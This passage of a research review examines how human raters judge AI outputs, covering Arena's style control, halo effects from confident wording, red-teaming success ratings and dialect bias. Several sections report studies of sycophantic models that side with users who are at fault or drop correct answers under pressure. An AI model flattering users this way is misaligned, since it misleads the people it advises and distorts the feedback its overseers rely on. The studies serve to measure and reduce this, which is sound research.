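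The experiment is more relevant to developers who use raters' justifications to check their data. Software errors can reverse recorded preferences. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, and says correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. If a developer showed raters a reversed record of their choices and asked them to explain it, many would probably write something plausible, so a plausible justification is poor evidence that the record is correct. Showing raters both answers again and asking them to choose would be a better check.

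It is uncertain how far the results apply to professional raters. Wu tested only 50 people, all from a general research website. Many professional platforms keep both answers on the screen while raters explain themselves, which would give them a much better chance of spotting the error.

Choice blindness experiments also cannot reveal which cues drove a choice. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers, then sees the shorter one presented as their choice and praises it for being concise. Concision did not lead them to choose the longer answer, but length may not have done so either. The rater could have chosen the longer answer for its accuracy or tone, or at random, and still praised the shorter one in the same words.

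## Length, formatting and confident wording

To find which cues lead to a choice, researchers need many judgments of varied outputs. One large source is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 22 November 2026, it had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard (Arena, 2026).

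The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by their scores, so wins raise a model's score regardless of why voters preferred it. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than users' experience suggested. *Does style matter?* describes the adjustment LMSYS made, known as style control.

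### How style control works

LMSYS measured four features of every answer. One was length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The others were the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, which models write in a simple notation called Markdown. For each feature, LMSYS calculated the relative difference between answers A and B:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

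A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for about 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS put these differences on a common scale and added them to the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(A wins) = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × list difference + γ₃ × header difference + γ₄ × bold difference

The γs are weights fitted for raters as a group. The regression also fits a strength for each AI model, so it can't attribute all the wins of a good, wordy model to length. The weight on length comes mainly from how results change between requests. It rises if models do better on the requests where they write more than their opponents.

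| Features that LMSYS included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two equally strong models format their answers alike, a length difference of one unit on the common scale gives the longer answer about a 56% chance of winning. Adding length to the regression lowers the weight on lists from 0.111 to 0.031, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

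The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length control only | Formatting control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Many models had nearly equal scores, so a modest effect of style could move one past several others. Controlling for formatting raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length raised it only two, which suggests that its plain layout had lowered its rank more than its brevity had.

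### Tone, loading time and position

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), the site's operators, by then called LMArena, extended the method to emojis and tone. They used a language model to sort the answers by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. In a regression that also included length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, a neutral tone −0.026 and a negative tone −0.043, all much smaller than the 0.238 for length. The weight on emojis was almost zero, so emojis seem to have mattered little apart from the cheerful tone that often comes with them.

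The differences look larger in the raw results, which do not adjust for length or for which model wrote the answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of the votes. Arena suggests that this happened when people asked for abuse, such as "Roast me". A rater who reports liking a friendly tone except when asking for an insult could be describing their votes better than any single weight on tone would.

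Models with an expressive style, such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the rankings under the new control, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena said Meta had customised this version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking based on people's ordinary use of the company's chat application, which occasionally shows users two answers to their latest message and asks which they prefer. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often writes long answers, from first place to fourth. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often left out Markdown, from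 ninth place to fifth.

Scale also found that people tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, and suggests that they may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, loading time would resemble the position of a stocking, a cue that few people would think to give as a reason. But Scale admits that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. For example, a model may take longer on some requests because it is working out a better answer, and a rater may also finish reading the slower answer last. Scale could test its explanation by delaying answers at random and asking people to explain their choices.

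Style control has since become a standard part of Arena's results. *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the tracking site LLM Reference, lists the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in late October 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception from August 2025 for models that search the web. Arena noticed that style affected those votes differently and returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied the effects.

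In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and it found two more biases in those votes. Raters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

### What the votes say about raters' self-knowledge

Arena's and Scale's analyses show that votes vary with style, but not that raters are unaware of this, because neither includes raters' reasons. Someone who voted for an answer with a numbered list might readily say that they chose it for the list.

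Style can also make an answer better, as when headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long one. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right. The style-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. It is not a full measure of quality, because some of the quality may lie in the style.

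To find out whether raters know what they reward, Arena would have to reformat some answers at random and ask raters right after they vote which features influenced their choice. About 60% of Scale's raters made three comparisons or fewer. If Arena's raters are similar, most would make too few comparisons to study individually, so Arena could compare formatting's effect on votes with raters' stated reasons only for groups.

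### Raters who were asked about errors

A rater asked only which answer is better can reward a pleasant style without misunderstanding the question. It is harder to defend a rater whose judgment of factual correctness depends partly on tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether this happens in two experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

They gave models three kinds of task: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Four language models of the time produced the outputs for the first experiment, and the researchers added texts written by people, for 900 in all. One group of paid raters marked each output yes or no for ten types of error:

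- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- the wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of what the request said
- self-contradiction

A separate group of raters scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues predicted these scores from the first group's error marks, using a regression that sets weak weights to zero. Six types of error predicted lower scores. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The other four types got zero weight, but they were also the rarest, so the experiment could not show how much they matter.

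The small weight on factual errors is poor evidence that raters care little about accuracy. The regression included only errors that the first group noticed, and the second experiment suggests that such raters miss most errors. The people who scored overall quality probably missed many too, and they could not penalise errors they had not seen. The researchers also did not ask them how much accuracy mattered.

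The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, which followed the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for particular errors changes how people judge overall quality. This is plausible, and it would mean that a list of criteria partly creates the preference it is supposed to measure. But people's scores should follow their own error marks more closely than someone else's even without this effect, so the comparison does not show how large the effect was.

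### The halo effect

To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two answers with the same model's answer to a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect more false statements or contradictions in them. Raters still marked them as worse on both counts. They had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality.

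This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression, or one striking feature, affects people's judgments of other qualities. Students in Nisbett and Wilson's study showed the same effect when they found a cold instructor's accent irritating. In terms of the lens model, raters seem to form the overall judgment early, and it then alters how they perceive the attributes it should rest on. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed an opinion of the answer at first sight and then assumed that a bad answer was likely to contain errors.

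Because of the halo effect, raters marked the misplaced answers down for factual errors and contradictions, which take more work to check, but not for repetition, refusal or formatting, which are easy to see. If a developer asks for separate scores on several attributes, the scores for the visible ones may therefore be independent of the rater's general opinion, while the scores for accuracy partly repeat it.

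### Confident answers and missed errors

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers. They told the models to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, or gave them no style instruction. This produced 1,500 answers in total. Raters saw only the answers. One group marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

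An instruction to sound confident might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers that raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
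| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported errors at less than a third of the rate for assertive answers that they did for cautious ones, while the researchers found errors at almost twice the rate. Raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They also missed misrepresentations of the request, reporting them in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%.

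Complex language had no such effect. Raters reported factual errors at about the same rate in complex answers (4.4%) as in simple ones (5.1%), so an expert-sounding style did not always make them more trusting.

The results for repetition are more surprising. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive answers, but raters reported it in only 1.2%. A confident tone is not evidence about whether a list repeats an item, even if it might reasonably suggest that the writer knows the facts. The gap hints that assertive answers made a better general impression and that raters then read them less critically. Raters did tend to score assertive answers higher for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may also have seemed more assertive because they were good.

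The experiment had only 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the researchers' own estimates of the error rates are rough. They also concede that their judgments were not strictly unbiased. The styles differed in more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find.

It is still a stronger case than the public votes. These raters were asked about factual accuracy and told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, yet their answers depended partly on how confident the text sounded. Nobody asked them whether tone had influenced them, so we can't be sure they were unaware of it. At 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median rate of over £13 an hour, a typical rater would have spent less than three minutes on a pair. Some may have knowingly skipped the search and trusted an answer that sounded right.

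### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In later experiments, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) changed the wording while keeping the model's answer the same. They showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice items from academic and professional subjects, and most participants had little relevant expertise. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

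In the main experiment on wording, 179 people saw model responses in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. Each person saw a question in only one version, and the researchers balanced the versions across people.

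Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an answer more when it was worded confidently. People also trusted it more with a short explanation than with none, and still more with a long one. But longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. The rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of the model's confidence, and the evidence favoured no real difference between the two.

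Their trust in confident wording was more reasonable. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 75 to 78% of the time, but the default explanations did not convey this, and people who read them could tell right from wrong only about 60% of the time. People judged more accurately in the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model had assigned its answer a low probability. In lens model terms, confident wording had higher ecological validity in these cases, so people who relied on it did better without changing how they judged.

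Participants gave probabilities but not reasons, so this experiment can't show whether they knew that length had swayed them. Some may have consciously believed that longer responses are more likely to be right.

### What raters wrote about length

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics rated four chatbots' answers to 23 requests over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They could explain their scores in writing, and two other researchers compared the explanations with the answers.

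Here raters did mention length. One objected that an answer was "too brief" when the analysts considered it clear and complete. Another complained that an answer named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question asked for one. Raters also tended to give higher scores to answers with many references, including some whose sources were poor or off topic. They rarely objected to irrelevant additions.

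The raters noticed when an answer was too short for them, and said so. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, which predicts that people will mention length when it supports a respectable complaint. It is less clear whether the raters knew how much a long answer could impress them. In one case, Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then described changes in the field as if they answered the question. None of the three raters reported a problem.

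The raters also mixed up the criteria in their explanations. A rater scoring correctness, for example, might write about the answer's depth. In another case, all three gave an answer the same score, but one called it out of date, another incomplete and the third off topic. Each may have been right about their own reason, but a developer who read only one explanation could easily draw the wrong conclusion about why the answer had failed.

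The study is more useful for examples than for measurement. All three raters belonged to the research team, and Oliveira and colleagues did not estimate how much each cue influenced the scores. The claim that raters relied on length and references comes from the analysts' reading of the comments.

### The same answers read aloud

If people prefer longer answers only because those answers contain more, it should matter little whether they read or hear them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 requests from PRISM, each with two answers, and randomly assigned 94 raters to read the answers or hear them in a synthetic voice. Both groups got the two answers to a request one after the other and scored each from 1 to 100. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could skip around in it.

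Both readers and listeners scored longer answers higher, as raters had in PRISM. The same increase in length went with a rise of 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). In a follow-up where raters also heard the earlier conversation, length had almost no effect, though the follow-up used only 30 of the requests and a few dozen raters.

Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners can't skim an answer or see how long it is, so they have less chance to use its length as a shortcut. If so, part of the effect in text comes from the look of a long answer rather than its content. Alternatively, listeners may have valued the same content less because a long recording takes more of their time and its details are harder to remember.

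The two groups preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 requests, about what chance would produce. Agreement was higher when both groups had a clear favourite, so many of the disagreements probably involved answers of similar quality. The groups also disagreed more often on requests that made sense only with the previous message (68%, against 35% for the others). Both groups gave higher scores to whichever answer came second.

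After each comparison, raters could write why they had preferred an answer. The researchers compared the words each group used and found that readers more often wrote "detail" and "response", while listeners more often wrote "user" and "help". Readers' scores also followed length more closely, so they may have had some idea of what they were rewarding. But word counts for a whole group can't show whether the raters who mentioned detail were the ones who favoured long answers, or whether those answers were more detailed or only looked that way on the screen.

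## Flattering answers

Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. An analyst can measure length from the answer alone, but not agreement, because the same answer may flatter one user and contradict another. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A rater might reward sycophancy knowingly, because reassurance is pleasant, or might mistake agreement for good judgment.

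### Agreement in preference labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Wu later used. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 24 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or better supported. They then coded each comparison as +1, 0 or −1 and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices.

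For two of the features, GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user stated, and which agreed better with those the user implied. The regression could not reliably separate the effects of these two features, so the researchers reported their combined effect.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger one. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning. No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, so in an otherwise equal pair, even a strong feature raised it only from 50% to about 56%.

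The weight on agreement measures more than a taste for flattery, because GPT-4's question combined preferences with beliefs. An answer that respected a user's wish for meatless recipes would count as agreeing, as would one that endorsed a false belief. The raters also gave no reasons, so the analysis can't show whether they knew that agreement influenced their judgments.

### Advice on personal conflicts

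Later experiments varied agreement directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

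The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, making it either warm and casual or machine-like. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told the rest that an AI had.

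In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how participants' ratings, on scales of about seven points, differed when the model sided with them.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict |
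|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

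Participants preferred the adviser that took their side, even though it left them less willing to apologise or make amends. A warm tone had little effect on the ratings, so friendliness doesn't explain this preference.

However, the comparison reply was always disapproving, so the ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for agreement. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

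### Whether the flattering AI seemed objective

Participants also wrote short reflections on the AI before filling in the scales. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to check these reflections for remarks that the AI was objective or unbiased. GPT-4o found such remarks in 7% of reflections by people whose AI had taken their side and 8% of the other reflections, not a significant difference (p = 0.18).

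People who used the flattering AI called it objective at least as often as the others did, and some praised its "honest assessment". We would expect them to call it objective less often if they had realised that it would side with them whatever they had done. This suggests that at least some of them took agreement as a sign of good judgment without noticing that it had swayed them.

But more than nine in ten people in both groups wrote nothing about objectivity, so we can't tell whether they thought the AI was objective. The instructions for the imagined conflicts were about how people might feel and act afterwards, so people had little reason to comment on bias. The critical AI was also as one-sided as the flattering one, so similar percentages could mean that people noticed the bias in both or in neither. Someone could know that the AI had agreed with them and still call it objective, because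 they believed they were right.

In the experiment that varied the stated source, which appears only in the 2026 article, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. The main article reports that flattery had larger effects on people who saw the adviser as more objective. It doesn't report whether the flattering adviser seemed more objective on average, which would be better evidence of whether people noticed the bias. People might also have seen the adviser as objective because its reply had already convinced them.

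### Four versions of one chatbot

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. They tested each version's accuracy on ordinary questions and on a set where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. They also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person talked to one version and rated it on five-point scales.

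| Version of the chatbot | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: judges claims on their merits | 53% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline: no special instructions | 54% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic: supportive, with gentle criticism | 54% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
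| Highly sycophantic: puts agreement before accuracy | 54% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version was by far the most accurate under pressure, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others and trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. Naveed and Fain contrast these ratings with an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness most often as a trait they wanted from AI.

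That contrast doesn't show that people misjudge what they want. The survey involved different people, and the participants in this study never saw the accuracy tests. They discussed matters of opinion, where they had little chance to catch the highly sycophantic version abandoning a correct answer. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement.

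Neither sycophantic version of the chatbot was significantly more popular than the baseline. But the baseline already agreed with users often. On one test of opinions about language research, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time.

### Agreement, flattery and enthusiasm

People like some parts of sycophancy and dislike others. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. From these ratings they built an eight-item questionnaire with three parts:

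- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

They tested the questionnaire on two samples of almost 300 people each, using conversations in which the chatbot had instructions to flatter or challenge the user. The table shows how strongly each part of the questionnaire correlated with other opinions of the chatbot, with one figure per sample.

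| | Trust | Quality of information | Intention to use | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Readers easily noticed agreement when the questionnaire asked about it. In one sample, they rated the flattering chatbot 4.5 out of 5 for uncritical agreement and the challenging one 2.7. But agreement was almost unrelated to trust. Readers thought less of a chatbot that seemed to be trying to win favour and more of one that seemed enthusiastic. In PRISM, phrases of praise and validation also had almost no association with raters' scores.

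These are only correlations. Because "excessive flattery" is a criticism, someone who disliked the chatbot for another reason may have been quicker to accuse it of flattery.

The readers also saw the chatbot flatter someone else, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants took the user's place and trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. Rehani and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to notice flattery directed at them, because agreement seems appropriate when they think their own view makes sense. If so, raters who review other people's conversations may notice sycophancy more easily than users who vote on answers to their own questions. The two studies used different conversations and questions, though, so a direct test would need to show the same replies to both recipients and outside readers.

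### Do people knowingly choose warmth?

Someone who asks for advice after a bad day may know that they want comfort. In that case, a high rating for a flattering answer would accurately reflect what they like rather than a bias they had failed to notice.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. These participants were especially likely to say that their choice had understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice, and less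 likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Many of these people therefore seem to have known they were choosing a pleasant conversation. In a separate experiment, 391 participants rated the affirming AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. This suggests people can enjoy affirmation without thinking it makes the information better.

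However, people may not know what made them feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three versions the same instructions on tone and formatting and varied only how each responded to the user's views, so agreement probably produced the feeling.

A conscious preference for warmth also doesn't easily explain why participants in Cheng and colleagues' study saw the agreeing AI as more competent. The competence measure covered how capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous the AI seemed, and someone who just enjoys reassurance has no reason to rate it higher on these qualities. The higher ratings look more like a halo effect from the AI's agreement. But because the comparison AI was critical, participants may instead have marked it down for telling them they were wrong.

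People can know that they want affirmation from an AI without knowing how it may affect them. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an affirming, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks or had no AI conversations. Those with the affirming AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

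### How to tell the difference

To tell whether raters knowingly prefer agreement or are influenced by it without noticing, researchers would need to vary agreement and tone independently, so that some answers disagree warmly and others agree coldly. They could then compare the weight each rater reports giving to agreement against the weight estimated from their ratings.

A rater who says they like answers that agree with them, and who rates those answers higher, knows they have this preference. If another rater says agreement doesn't matter but rewards it just as much, they may be unaware of its influence or embarrassed to admit it.

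Researchers could reduce the role of embarrassment by showing people how the same AI responds to the other side of their dispute. Naveed and Fain tested their chatbots on 1,591 pairs of scenarios that described the same conflict from opposite perspectives. The highly sycophantic version told both sides they were not at fault in 63% of the pairs, compared with 25% for the baseline. Participants who saw this happen in their own dispute would have good reason to think less of the AI's advice if they had treated its agreement as evidence that they were right. They would have much less reason to change their rating if they had only wanted comfort.

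Cheng and colleagues think that preferences may shift once people can see sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. But a drop in ratings alone would be ambiguous, because people who knowingly enjoy agreement may still want it to be sincere. Researchers should ask people to rate separately how pleasant the conversation was and how good the advice was, before and after they see the other reply. If only the advice rating falls, people had probably been treating agreement as a sign of quality without realising it.

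## Harm ratings and red-teaming

People who rate advice can judge it by what they find pleasant or useful. In red-teaming, raters decide whether an output was harmful and whether the attack succeeded. The two answers can differ, because a model can do what an attacker asked without producing anything dangerous.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes a silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza. The model has complied, but the headline is unlikely to mislead anyone. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 outputs using a written rule that varied with the request. Steps for weapons or hacking counted as a successful attack even if they wouldn't work, while fake news counted only if it could do harm.

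Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the software that scored the outputs. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic scoring methods on the same 1,040 outputs, the methods disagreed about only 112, but these included 39 of the 48 outputs that the human rater had counted as successes.

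### Red-teamers and reviewers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from its models. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. After each conversation, the red-teamers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time.

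Three other people then reviewed each of 1,000 conversations and rated the red-teamer's success on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Raters compared | Rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | Five-point scale | 0.32 |
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
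| Three reviewers only | Success or not | 0.55 |

The lowest figure exaggerates the disagreement because this kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as mismatched as a 0 and a 4. But even with a kappa of 0.55, two reviewers who each called 35% of attempts successful would give opposite verdicts on about one conversation in five.

Red-teamers knew what they had been trying to achieve, so they may have judged success against a private goal. If so, they should agree less with the reviewers than the reviewers do with each other. They did agree less, but not by much. Kappa was 0.55 among the three reviewers and 0.49 among all four raters. Half of the pairs among the four include the red-teamer, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.43 between a red-teamer and a reviewer. Most of the disagreement therefore also existed among the reviewers, who had read the same conversation under the same instructions.

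Some raters may have judged whether the model complied, while others considered the consequences of its answer. In 916 attempts, red-teamers sought personal information, and the model sometimes made up an address. One rater could call such an attack a success because the model gave out an address, and another could call it a failure because the address was fake. Raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that all their red-teamers could evaluate instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. Someone who can't check the chemistry may have to rely on cues such as detail and a confident tone. Raters didn't give reasons for their ratings, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

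Red-teamers and expert raters can disagree even when failure is clearly defined. In a pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) specified what each application must not do, such as reveal the plot of a television series. Red-teamers reported how many of their attempts had worked, and expert raters labelled violations in the conversations. NIST converted both to a ten-point risk scale. In its three example applications, the experts' labels gave scores of 3.9, 5.4 and 4.2, while the red-teamers' reports gave 2.0, 3.1 and 1.9. The red-teamers may have missed violations, but the gap could also come from how NIST converted counts and labels to the same scale.

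### Telling raters about a writer's dialect

Raters sometimes judge differently when they have more information. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are harmless. In two widely used datasets, tweets that were more likely to be in this dialect were also more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). The correlations could result from how the datasets' creators chose the tweets, so the researchers ran an experiment.

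Three separate groups of people rated 1,351 tweets, and each tweet received five ratings from each group. The control group of 110 people saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also saw the dialect that software had detected, and a third group of 81 saw the tweet and the writer's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" when asked whether a tweet in African American English was offensive.

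| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Sap and colleagues counted "maybe" as half a yes. The average answer to the first question was 0.55 in the uninformed group and 0.44 in both informed groups. Only the information about race made a statistically significant difference to whether raters were offended themselves, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

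If the control group had already been allowing for dialect, this information should have changed little. The drop therefore suggests that many raters had not considered the dialect or had not recognised it. It is weaker evidence that they didn't know which cues they were using, because a rater in the control group could have correctly said "I marked it because of that word" without knowing what the word meant to the writer.

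Both informed groups also got more than a reminder. Their instructions explained, with examples, that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some raters may have learned something new, while others may have followed the hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Nobody rated the same tweet before and after reading the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show anyone correcting their own judgment. A better test of awareness would name the dialect without the hint and include some tweets that its speakers find insulting. Raters who understood the dialect would still mark those as offensive.

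Telling raters which dialect a text is in may not help all of them. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and other colleagues examined how raters' beliefs relate to their toxicity ratings. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the results, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Naming the dialect could make such raters' judgments more biased, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that it sometimes reinforces raters' biases.

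### Ratings without a preference

Raters can only know what drives their preference if they have one. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers often train models on ratings that don't reflect a preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on many policy questions, people's answers at different times were almost unrelated. Converse called these answers non-attitudes, meaning that people had no opinion but answered anyway.

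Ghafouri and colleagues describe a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. To illustrate it, they searched PRISM for cases where a rater scored the same answer to the same message twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and sorted them by hand.

| Type | What lies behind the score | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
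| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
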